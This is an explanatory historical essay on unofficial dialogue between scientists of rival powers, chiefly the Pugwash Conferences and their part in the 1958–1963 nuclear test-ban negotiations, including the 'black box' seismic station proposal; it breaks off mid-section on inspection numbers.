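# Track-two dialogue between scientists of rival powers: what the record since 1955 shows

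## What track-two dialogue is and how its influence can be judged

Track-two dialogue is unofficial, usually private discussion of security questions between people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. Participants may be scientists, retired officers, former diplomats or academics. They cannot sign agreements or make commitments for their governments, but they can try an idea on someone from the other side, hear the objections and report back at home. Scientists have run some of the longest-lived dialogues. The best known, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, began in 1957, when twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. American and Chinese specialists have since used the format to discuss nuclear weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

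The name "track two" distinguishes these talks from track one, the official talks between governments, in which delegates follow instructions and can bind a state. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial but include some serving officials, usually in a private capacity. A back channel is a private route by which governments pass messages to each other outside normal diplomacy, through a messenger who speaks on their behalf. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried such messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963. In practice, the categories can overlap. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in quiet discussions between American and Soviet scientists, writes in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that such discussions sometimes amounted to an informal back channel.

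### What scientists bring to the table

Scientists start with technical authority. A minister deciding on a treaty needs someone to explain physical facts, such as whether instruments can tell a buried explosion from an earthquake.

A few nuclear terms recur in these conversations. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so terrible that no attacker would risk it. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. A second strike is the retaliation a country can still deliver after a first strike, and deterrence depends on it. Verification means checking, with remote instruments or on-site inspectors, that the other side is keeping an agreement.

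Scientists also shared a profession before the dialogue began. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe the founders as people of roughly the same age, mostly physicists, some of whom had known each other since the interwar years. Pugwash's leaders held that scientists shared a common language and could set national loyalties aside during discussions. In practice, participants kept those loyalties. Kraft and Sachse call the leaders' claims indispensable myths, because the myths drew scientists in and kept them coming back when relations between the blocs were bad.

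The third asset is a connection to government at home, and the two sides were very unequal in this. Soviet participants belonged to the scientific and political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Their government picked them for reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Western participants could criticise their governments freely, but officials often distrusted them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses the term "paradox of state strength" to describe how scientists in the closed system had more direct access to their leaders.

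### From a conversation to a decision

A dialogue changes what rival states do only if each of these steps happens. People from both sides meet, and one persuades another. The persuaded person takes the argument home to an official with the power to decide. That official then decides differently, and the rival government responds in a way that makes the change worth keeping.

The sequence can fail at any step. Governments can obstruct meetings. In the early 1960s the US State Department forbade members of an official arms control advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019). Persuasion can also fail, and Kraft and Sachse found that posturing along national and bloc lines was a constant feature of Pugwash meetings. A scientist who is persuaded may lack access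 to officials. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who was Pugwash's secretary general from 1959 to 1973, was a political outsider in Britain, and he and others like him often had to rely on better-placed colleagues to reach officials. An argument that reaches a leader can still make no difference, because the leader already agreed with it or paid more attention to the military.

As an illustration, if each of the six steps (meeting, persuading, taking the idea home, reaching a decision-maker, changing the decision, drawing a response) had a 70 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). In practice the steps are not independent, because a dialogue whose members already advise ministers will do better at several of them together. This is one reason organisers care so much about whom they invite.

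Governments can also influence the scientists who take part. Reviewing work on Chinese participation in Pugwash, the historian Lodovica Clavarino pointed out in the 2019 forum that "impact" covers the regime's effect on its scientists as well as their effect on the regime. The Soviet government, too, used Pugwash to advance its own interests. A message from a track-two meeting may therefore be a government's position rather than the scientist's own, and the listener has to work out which.

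### How experts might move a state

The simplest explanation of how track-two dialogue influences policy is that it introduces new ideas. Participants know what worries their own government but do not have to defend its current position, so they can examine options that an official negotiator could not safely raise. An idea may also be familiar to one side and new to the other, which learns of it through the dialogue. This is how dialogue is usually said to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the best-studied case.

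Another explanation for track-two influence is that repeated contact builds trust. Pugwash participants were expected not to tell outsiders who had said what, and the organisers set aside small private rooms for impromptu meetings and arranged picnics, concerts and walks. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch both became close friends with the Soviet academician Aleksandr Topchiev. But friendship between scientists falls far short of trust between governments. Personal trust more plausibly helps with persuasion, because a Soviet physicist who believes an American colleague is sincere will give more thought to the claim that a weapon is bad for both countries.

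The most developed theory is that of "epistemic communities". Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes what in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which outcomes;
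- criteria for weighing and accepting evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their competence, presumably in the belief that people will be better off for it.

In Haas's account, leaders may be uncertain what their own interests require when a policy's success depends heavily on what other states do, or when its consequences are hard to estimate. They turn to specialists, who explain how the processes work and what a given action would probably bring about. These experts can tell a government outright what its interest is, or point out the features of a problem from which officials draw their own conclusion. If members of the community then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of the routine and may outlast the circumstances that first made them welcome.

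This theory fits nuclear strategy well. Adler argued in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that because nobody had experienced a nuclear war, leaders' expectations about one depended on abstract models and causal theories, which an American epistemic community had developed. He held that this community played a key role in creating an international understanding and practice of arms control. He described Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which people established and maintained connections. Kraft and Sachse like the image because it suggests that Pugwash did more than carry messages and acted as a broker between allies as well as adversaries.

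Haas concluded that the international distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow experts' preferences. One study in his special issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, indicated that experts could reach agreement only in areas removed from active politics. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticized most later research for looking narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

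The term "epistemic community" also does not fit Pugwash well, because Haas's definition requires members to share causal beliefs already, and the people at Pugwash often did not. In the 1960s Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while the American and Soviet delegates started from deterrence. Evangelista adds in the 2019 forum that even the Soviet scientists did not at first accept the American account of how deterrence worked. It seems better to treat the American arms controllers as the epistemic community and Pugwash as one of the places where they recruited.

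### A test for claims of influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference a dialogue made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a government had a 60 per cent chance of accepting a treaty anyway, and its scientists' advocacy raised the chance to 80 per cent. The dialogue then added twenty percentage points. That may have helped a great deal given the stakes, but it would be wrong to say the dialogue "produced" the treaty. Nobody can measure such percentages for a cabinet or a politburo, but they help show that influence comes in degrees.

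A claim of influence can be settled with evidence on four points: what the government believed before, what changed, who carried the argument and to whom, and what else explains the change.

A claim can pass the first three and fail the last. Suppose a leader who once dismissed an argument begins to use it some months after scientists he respects bring it home from a conference. He may have been persuaded, or he may have wanted an agreement for economic reasons and adopted the other side's vocabulary to make bargaining easier. His public statements would read the same in either case. Minutes of internal meetings or a record of what he told his own generals could show which explanation is right.

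The studies in Haas's special issue tried to isolate the effect of experts in two ways. They followed policymakers' beliefs in one country over time, and they compared countries that had an active expert community with countries that did not. The second method can hardly be used for the superpowers, since both had scientists at Pugwash from the first conference on. That leaves the slower work of tracing particular arguments from person to person.

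### Why the evidence is weak

Much of the testimony comes from participants. Rotblat, who helped found Pugwash, also wrote many of the works about it. Historians need these accounts because participants are often the only witnesses to a private conversation, but participants know more about their own contribution than about the competing pressures on a government.

Documents are scarce, partly because the leaders of Pugwash, according to Kraft and Sachse, preferred to do business in person or by telephone and were wary of putting anything sensitive on paper. The minutes of their governing committee are typically little more than lists of agenda points. The government files that might show what officials did with a scientist's report concern nuclear policy, and many remain classified.

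Evangelista had better access to evidence than most researchers. In the 1990s he was able to use the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He considers a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, particularly valuable. It covers the results of fifteen years' work, and Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued support from his government. It is therefore good evidence of what he thought his superiors valued, but weaker evidence that the dialogue had achieved it.

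The selection of cases also introduces bias. Historians who look for the origins of a treaty find the scientists who argued for it, but few people study dialogues that changed nothing, because those left no treaty to explain. Successful cases can show how influence works, but judging how often it occurs requires studying the failures as well.

Kraft and Sachse respond to these difficulties by proposing that historians stop focusing on influence in the narrow sense and consider other signs of significance. One is Pugwash's durability, which they suggest indicates its usefulness. That approach is reasonable for a historian of science, but an organisation can last because its members value it, or because governments find it a convenient place to listen, without changing any decision.

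### What reviews and surveys have established

The historian Paul Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) is the broadest survey of the research. He found a growing literature, strongest on the antinuclear movement, Pugwash's work across borders, and how its national groups worked with and against their governments. He also found that Pugwash's private meetings, complicated structure and lack of an institutional archive hinder a full assessment.

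Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, funded the project that produced Rubinson's review. Its head at the time, Karnofsky (2019), wrote in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* that Rubinson had made a fairly strong case that Pugwash influenced national and international politics, above all through the test ban treaty of 1963 and the ABM Treaty. For both treaties, Rubinson cites people closely involved in the negotiations who directly credited the Pugwash conferences. Karnofsky added that a literature review is not a case study, and that he had not examined a highly detailed case for the group's impact.

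Some retellings are less cautious. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, a website about philanthropy and global risks, says there is "relatively strong evidence" that Pugwash played a key role in enabling the two treaties. It also repeats a remark that the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, reportedly made to Rotblat, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. The remark deserves some weight because Gorbachev was in a position to know, but it was also a compliment to the organisation's co-founder. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on Pugwash in the present century, describe its "modest impact on world politics".

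Rubinson reports that by October 1965 the American Pugwash group had taken in $27,793.56 for the year and faced a shortfall of about $9,000. No comparably exact record exists of what the meetings achieved.

More recent research on civil society and nuclear policy faces the same difficulty, even with witnesses who are alive and willing to talk. For *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2025), Onderco and a colleague interviewed more than forty campaigners, academics, think-tank staff and funders, who disagreed about what impact was. Some meant a treaty, others a seat in a discussion that had once excluded them, and others simply visibility. Onderco's answer to whether civil society had directly reduced the risk of nuclear use leaned towards "not really", but he found more success in building networks and bringing in new ideas and voices. Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House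 stressed timing. She doubted that one of her papers, which had some effect on governments, would have had the same effect ten years earlier. These findings bear only indirectly on track two, because most of these people were campaigning or funding rather than holding private talks with a rival power, but they show how much a judgement of impact depends on the goal chosen.

Few studies of track-two dialogue are statistical. Chen (2019), in *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime*, assembled records of about 5,000 scientists who attended Pugwash meetings and compared them with the nuclear treaties that states joined between 1957 and 2007. He looked for pairs of states that were linked by a treaty and in which a scientist from one had attended Pugwash with a scientist from the other. His statistical model of the whole network allowed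 for other reasons why states might cooperate, such as belonging to the same region or holding similar positions on treaties in general. Treaty ties and Pugwash ties reinforced each other in four of the five periods he examined.

Chen reads this as influence in both directions. Scientists supply information that helps states to agree, and states decide which contacts to permit. The pattern cannot show which came first in any particular case. In the two periods from 1985 to 1999, states with open political systems drove the link, and he argues that scientists in such systems can reach officials. This is hard to reconcile with Evangelista's view that the closed Soviet system gave its scientists easier access, although Chen's data cover many countries and many kinds of nuclear treaty, while Evangelista was writing about a few men in Moscow.

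## 1955–1960: the Pugwash Conferences and the governments that watched them

The Pugwash Conferences began with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a statement about the hydrogen bomb that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. The manifesto warned that the new weapon threatened the survival of the human race and that fallout from tests was already a danger. It asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to hold a conference.

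Only one signatory of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc. Russell had sent a draft to only one Soviet scientist, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. The historian Fabian Lüscher found in *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020) that the Communist Party's ruling Presidium cleared Skobeltsyn's reply. The reply was cautiously favourable but asked for a meeting to edit the text, and no meeting took place.

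The party did let its scientists explore the idea of a conference. In October 1956 Aleksandr Topchiev, who ran much of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, met Russell in the Welsh village of Chirk. Russell assured him that participants would come as scientists, not politicians. He then asked what Topchiev thought of events in Hungary, where an uprising had begun two days earlier. By his own account, Topchiev answered that he could not get Soviet newspapers there and that the English ones contradicted each other.

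The organisers had hoped to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. They turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born steel and railway magnate in Ohio, who had offered within days of the manifesto to pay for the conference. According to the Nobel Prize website, he paid on condition that the scientists stayed independent and spoke their minds. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, her study of Eaton's part in Pugwash, writes that his original offer had a different condition, that the scientists meet at his lodge in Pugwash, the village where he grew up. Russell and Joseph Rotblat eventually accepted, but insisted on keeping the conference separate from Eaton's other activities.

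Zaidi (2023), in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, counts twenty-three participants at the July 1957 meeting, which is usually described as a gathering of twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet. Russell and Rotblat left the left-wing physicist Eric Burhop off the list, with his agreement, to make the gathering look more centrist. The twenty-two on the list included a Harvard law professor, and only three of the four Soviet participants were scientists. The fourth, whom the party leadership had also approved, was Vladimir Pavlichenko, a translator who monitored the meeting for the KGB.

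### The working rules

In December 1957 Russell, Rotblat, Skobeltsyn, Eugene Rabinowitch and the British physicist Cecil Powell formed a Continuing Committee to run further conferences. A year later it had nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The committee chose the places, the programme and the guests, which gave it firm control over an organisation that valued its informality.

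People attended by invitation only, usually after someone already involved had recommended them, so the committee could look for scientists with standing and political connections. It also tried to invite Westerners from both left and right, because a conference full of left-wing scientists would have confirmed the suspicion that Pugwash was a communist front. Pugwash had no formal membership, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another.

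Participants attended as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" in Rotblat's phrase, so that no remark committed a government. The rule against attributing remarks to named speakers helped them speak frankly. At the 1959 conference in Baden, near Vienna, the leaders described their policy as "private but not secret". Sessions were closed, and the proceedings went to all past participants and to heads of government, but not to the press.

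Small working groups became routine in 1961 and gave specialists time to examine in detail problems that a full session could only touch on. The committee began to encourage national groups in 1958, and there were ten by 1962. These groups gave Pugwash a presence in each country between conferences. They had some autonomy, but Kraft and Sachse found that each had to send the committee an annual report and an agreed sum of money. The committee repeatedly declined to register Pugwash as a non-governmental organisation because influential members feared that formal status would erode its independence and slow its response to a crisis.

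Besides connecting scientists, the committee at first wanted to influence governments through small private meetings and educate the public through large public ones. The March 1958 conference at Lac Beauport in Quebec was the model for the private meetings. The September 1958 conference at Kitzbühel and Vienna was the first public one, and ended with a ceremony and a long declaration. But too few of the Americans at the private meetings had influence in Washington, and the Soviet and Chinese press covered the Vienna conference extensively while the Western press gave it little coverage. From 1959 the committee put most of its effort into private meetings.

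### What Moscow wanted

The Soviet government saw a use for Pugwash within a month of the first conference. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Central Committee that scientists abroad were turning against nuclear tests and that the party should exploit this. On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee ordered that the press cover Pugwash and that a large conference be held in the Soviet Union, and told the scientists who had attended the Nova Scotia meeting to promote it among their Western contacts.

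By 13 August officials had collected 198 scientists' signatures for a statement that praised the Pugwash meeting and backed the latest Soviet proposal, a test halt without inspection. Three days later Topchiev published an article in *Pravda* and Skobeltsyn published an almost identical one in *Izvestia*. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars met in Moscow, where the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov said he was happy that the government shared their view of atomic weapons.

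But Soviet scientists did more than repeat the official line. Lüscher describes them as loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues, and Topchiev's report to the Academy in August 1957 shows him trying to satisfy both. He mentioned fierce political disagreements, especially between the Americans and his own delegation, which showed his superiors that he had conceded nothing. He also wrote that scientists from different social systems could find a common language, which gave his superiors a reason to let him go again.

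The two sides also wanted different kinds of meeting. Eaton's office sent a questionnaire on the future of the conferences to 35,000 scientists, 5,000 of them in the Soviet Union. Of the Soviet scientists, 83 per cent replied, compared with 20 per cent of those in Western countries. Soviet respondents overwhelmingly favoured large open meetings aimed at public opinion, while most Westerners who replied preferred small ones on specific problems. The Soviet Academy organised the Soviet side of the survey and probably evaluated the answers too, so the figures are a better guide to official policy than to private opinion.

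Some later critics concluded that scientists who campaigned for arms control were unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, accept that the Eastern bloc tried to influence Western debates about peace, but think the effect on policy is far from clear. The 1957 campaign supports that judgement, because it shows that Moscow used Pugwash for propaganda but that most of it reached Soviet readers.

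### A common language?

The Vienna declaration of 1958 contained the boldest statement of the idea behind Pugwash, that scientists of different nations "easily find a common basis of understanding", whatever their politics. Rabinowitch and Rotblat, who helped to draft it, were not neutral on this point, because they needed to recruit scientists and impress governments. Neither was Topchiev, who had his own reason for making a similar claim in Moscow.

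Kraft and Sachse found that posturing along bloc lines got worse at moments of crisis, and that the leaders knew their claim was mostly an unattainable ideal. At the 1959 conference in Baden, for example, sessions on the stalled test-ban negotiations became heated, and both sides made accusations. Rotblat blamed a misunderstanding about how each country handled reports of official talks, a subject that the participants' shared knowledge of physics did not help them understand.

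A weaker version of the claim is better supported. Scientists knew one another's published work, and many trusted one another's professional honesty, so they had a reason to attend the conferences and to return after a quarrel. This mattered in the late 1950s, when scientists from rival powers had few other places to talk.

### Eaton's money and Eaton's politics

Eaton paid for the three Canadian conferences of 1957 to 1959, and gave $10,000 of the $24,000 donated for Americans' travel to Austria in 1958. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff typed papers through the night, and at Lac Beauport processed nearly 1,000 pages. The organisers ran the Baden conference without him, and Rotblat judged it less effective, probably because of poor organisation.

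Cyrus Eaton also had strong political opinions and his own press office. In a television interview in May 1958 he compared the FBI to the Gestapo, and the chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities threatened to subpoena him, but he never received a subpoena. He called for the dismissal of the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, became a friend of Nikita Khrushchev, and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Since 1955 he had also hosted conferences of educators and other intellectuals at Pugwash, and neither he nor the newspapers took much care to distinguish these from the scientists' meetings.

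Eaton's involvement was dangerous for the American scientists. In September 1959 he telegraphed the committee asking it to endorse Khrushchev's new proposal for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch refused, because Pugwash could hold scientists together only if it avoided public statements that seemed to favour one side. Eaton's funding also made it harder to raise money elsewhere. The Ford Foundation turned down a request in early 1960, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it thought Eaton was already paying enough.

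The Soviet members of the committee thought the Americans were making too much of this. When the committee discussed Eaton in June 1960, Skobeltsyn remarked that if Eaton bent the truth about Pugwash, the scientists did too, because they called their meetings conferences of scientists when this was not always strictly true. The break came that September, when Eaton told the press that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because the US State Department refused to admit Chinese physicists. The committee's three American members replied in a public letter that scientists had planned and directed the conferences from the start, and that Eaton would from then on attend only as a guest.

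Zaidi thinks historians have been unfair to Eaton. He argues that Eaton had a serious programme of his own, to bring together intellectuals of all kinds, and that the informal style that made the early conferences pleasant owed much to the meetings he was already holding. In June 1960 the committee decided to correct Eaton's account by writing "a true history of Pugwash". Rotblat was settling a dispute as well as recording events when he wrote the official history, published in 1962. It traced the conferences to the activism of atomic scientists and reduced Eaton to a source of funds and logistical help.

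Congress still attacked Pugwash after the separation. In May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff study which claimed that communists had exploited the conferences. It devoted twelve pages to Eaton, whose motive it said was sympathy for Soviet policy, and accused Russell of setting an anti-American tone. The KGB's man in the Soviet delegation and the press campaign of 1957 were real grounds for suspicion, but the study concentrated on Eaton, whom the scientists had already demoted, and Russell, who was drifting away from them.

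### Access and its price

By the time the Senate study appeared, Pugwash had participants in the White House, which blunted the criticism. Rabinowitch had set out the choice behind this in a letter to Rotblat in May 1959. Pugwash could try to rouse scientists and the public, in which case it need not worry about seeming respectable to officials. It could also provide an indirect channel between governments, but it would then need the trust of the "establishments". Rabinowitch thought the channel mattered much more. He wanted participants such as Edward Bullard, who had led a British delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, and believed the private meetings could do very well without campaigners such as Powell and the American chemist Linus Pauling.

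The committee had difficulty recruiting Americans who were "well in with government" for the conference planned for Moscow in 1960. It first set the conference for April, but too few accepted to balance a distinguished Soviet delegation, so it chose September instead. Several Americans then withdrew during the presidential election campaign, and Rotblat had to postpone again.

The committee held an emergency meeting in London that September. Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was likely to become science adviser if John F. Kennedy won the presidential election, said his colleagues feared attacks at home if they went to Moscow. Topchiev tried to reassure him that the Soviet Union held Pugwash in the highest regard, but this made the Americans more anxious.

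Topchiev eventually accepted their terms: a private meeting after the election, with no publicity unless the committee approved it. His concession is good evidence that Soviet officials, who had hoped for a mass movement, by then wanted to reach decision-makers in Washington enough to give up some of the publicity. The compromise depended much less on a common language of science than on each side understanding the other's political difficulties at home, which the committee's members had learned to do in three years of working together.

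The conference opened in late November, a few weeks after Kennedy's victory. Wiesner and Walt Rostow, both future Kennedy advisers, attended, and Sachse credits them with the first contact between the incoming administration and the Soviet government. Pugwash could now reach decision-makers on both sides, but it had not yet changed any of their decisions.

The British government changed its mind at about the same time. Its officials had dismissed the conferences as "communist front gatherings" and were still unsure about them in 1959. Then, like the Soviet government before them, they began to look for delegates they considered politically reliable. They asked John Cockcroft, a senior figure at the Atomic Energy Authority, to assemble a team for the Moscow conference that was also scientifically strong. The Foreign Office later backed the two conferences held in England in 1962 and tried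 to influence who attended and what they said.

The scientists kept this access partly by distancing themselves from colleagues. At the London meeting, Wiesner argued that Pauling should stay away from Moscow because he would bring bad publicity. A Senate subcommittee was pursuing Pauling for refusing to name fellow campaigners. Topchiev had asked in June for a message of solidarity with him, but the committee declined to send one. Russell was meanwhile giving more of his time to public protest with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. By the early 1960s, according to Kraft and Sachse, the Continuing Committee had come to regard Pauling, Russell and the physicist Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three took less part in Pugwash.

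## 1958–1963: scientists and the nuclear test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Admirers of Pugwash often list the treaty among the group's achievements. Scientists from both blocs worked on a test ban in technical talks that their governments convened in Geneva in 1958 and 1959, and in private discussions at Pugwash. In September 1962, six scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed a new way to monitor underground tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the proposal within a month, but the treaty his government signed the next summer did not use it.

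### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. A government could police a ban on tests in the air from outside its rival's territory, because such tests release radioactive debris and sound waves that travel long distances. A ban on underground tests was harder to police, because buried explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves, which are vibrations that travel through the earth.

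Seismologists had some ways to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so every instrument should record a first movement away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some instruments record a push while others record a pull. Depth also helps, because a source tens of kilometres down is too deep to be a buried bomb. But background vibration in the ground can hide these clues when the signal is weak. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so monitoring a treaty that covered smaller explosions would produce many more false alarms.

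### The official experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, sponsored by President Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Its members were scientists, but they attended for their governments. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, reports that the experts concluded a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or how an international commission would decide whether to send inspectors to a suspicious site.

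Because the experts met officially, their report had an immediate effect. The day after they finished it, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The three governments opened treaty negotiations on 31 October.

New American data undid the agreement within months. The US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests studied recordings from Hardtack II, a 1958 series of American underground tests. It concluded that earthquakes were harder to identify than the experts had thought, and that many more of them could be mistaken for small explosions. Eisenhower's science advisers announced the main findings on 5 January 1959. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned colleagues that the Soviets would see a "breach of faith". The Soviet delegation called the data a diversion and insisted on working only from the experts' report.

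The Air Force office's estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes was far too high, as Soviet scientists argued at the time and some Air Force scientists suspected. The work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the mistake. By March 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1963), American researchers had found two or three times fewer such earthquakes than they had expected.

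Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, had meanwhile raised another difficulty, that a test in a large enough cavern would be harder to detect. The blast would press on the walls too gently to break them, so much less of its energy would turn into seismic waves than in a tightly packed hole, where an explosion crushes the surrounding rock. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that a cavern could in theory weaken the signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. By the mistaken figures of the day, inspectors would have to check about 1,715 tremors a year to be sure of catching such a test. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

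Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, checked the cavern theory and conceded that it was correct. It was less clear whether anyone could build such a cavern. A ten-kiloton test would need one of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere about 124 metres across.

In late 1959 the governments sent scientists back to Geneva to discuss detecting underground tests. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that the Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about what instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation and later secretary of defense, wrote in December that Soviet scientists accepted the cavern theory in private and denied it in public sessions. Eisenhower complained publicly about "politically guided Soviet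 experts".

Politics guided scientists on both sides. The Soviet scientists were right about the number of earthquakes, but they were also defending their government's position. An official delegate could not concede a technical point without weakening his government's case, because every such point affected how many inspections the other side could demand. Scientists at an unofficial meeting such as Pugwash could concede a point without that consequence.

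### The quarrel over inspectors

By 1960 the negotiators had agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests. They still had to settle how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The United States and Britain wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors, but in July 1960 the Soviets offered three.

Each government had reasons beyond seismology for its position on inspection. Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, followed by the United States. In November the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections. The three-power talks broke down in January 1962 after 353 meetings,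 by the count in Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

### Black boxes

Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962, at Cambridge in late August and in London in early September. The London meeting led to a joint statement by three American and three Soviet scientists. In November, the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962) reported that the statement outlined a large system of unmanned seismic stations, soon called "black boxes". The instruments would be sealed and record automatically. An international commission would check them periodically for tampering and analyse the records. The six scientists hoped that, with so much more data, the commission "will need to request very few on-site inspections".

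American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed control posts and inspections, and senior US officials had discussed them in May 1960. The Pugwash group added a joint Soviet and American endorsement and proposed that the stations replace most inspections.

Three weeks after the London conference, in a private letter dated 28 September, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether he had noticed the suggestion (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He attributed it to two British participants, the geophysicist Edward Bullard and the physicist William Penney, of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority. He accepted it and pointed out that prominent American scientists and the Soviet participants had approved it too: "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement." But he wanted "mechanical control without men", with no inspections and only two or three stations on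 Soviet territory.

Kennedy discussed the letter the next day and secretly taped the conversation, which Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues transcribed in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. He called in his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had attended the Moscow Pugwash conference two years earlier, and asked what the Pugwash scientists had really said. To keep the correspondence secret, he told Wiesner that the Soviet version came from "one of their people that came to us".

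Wiesner already had the Pugwash statement and was having it studied. He said that its signatories had not specified a number of stations, only "enough". Two or three would do no good, he said, and "it has to be hundreds". Later in the conversation he said that 100 or 200, or perhaps 50, would make a very substantial difference, because some would always be close to the event. He thought the United States would still need some mandatory inspections in the earthquake zones. Kennedy replied along these lines on 8 October in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He wrote that the idea deserved "intensive development", but that it would take many more stations and a modest number of inspections.

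A Pugwash proposal had reached both leaders in less than a month, which was quick for an unofficial idea. Khrushchev thought the stations made inspectors unnecessary, while Kennedy thought they would only reduce the number of visits. The six scientists probably found the proposal easier to sign because it left out the numbers, but their governments disagreed over them.

The Cuban missile crisis interrupted the exchange in October. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote again, proposing three unmanned stations, or "black boxes", at named places in the Soviet Union and agreeing that foreigners could help run them. He also accepted two or three on-site inspections a year, after refusing any for the past year. The same day, a British minister told Parliament that unmanned stations could help but could not identify every tremor, so some inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

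Kennedy (1963) welcomed the return to inspection in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, sent on 28 December 1962 and released in January. But he objected that all three stations would be outside the areas with the most earthquakes, and so of little use in identifying earthquakes. He wanted several near Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and several near Tashkent, in Central Asia. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the three.

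Kennedy also distanced himself from the scientists. Khrushchev had described the black boxes as a British proposal with American agreement, but Kennedy replied that he had heard it was a Soviet one. He wrote that the Americans who signed the statement had spoken as individuals, that none was a seismologist, and that their agreement meant only that the subject deserved more study. In October, however, he had praised the suggestions of "British scientists Bullard and Penney".

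Pugwash participants also disagreed in public about the scheme. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117635*, a catalogue entry in the Bertrand Russell archives, describes a letter Joseph Rotblat wrote to the *New York Times* in about December 1962. He was responding to comments on the black boxes by Henry Kissinger, then an academic, who had been at the Cambridge conference.

### Two or three, or eight to ten

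Khrushchev explained his return to inspections by claiming that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington might accept two to four inspections a year.

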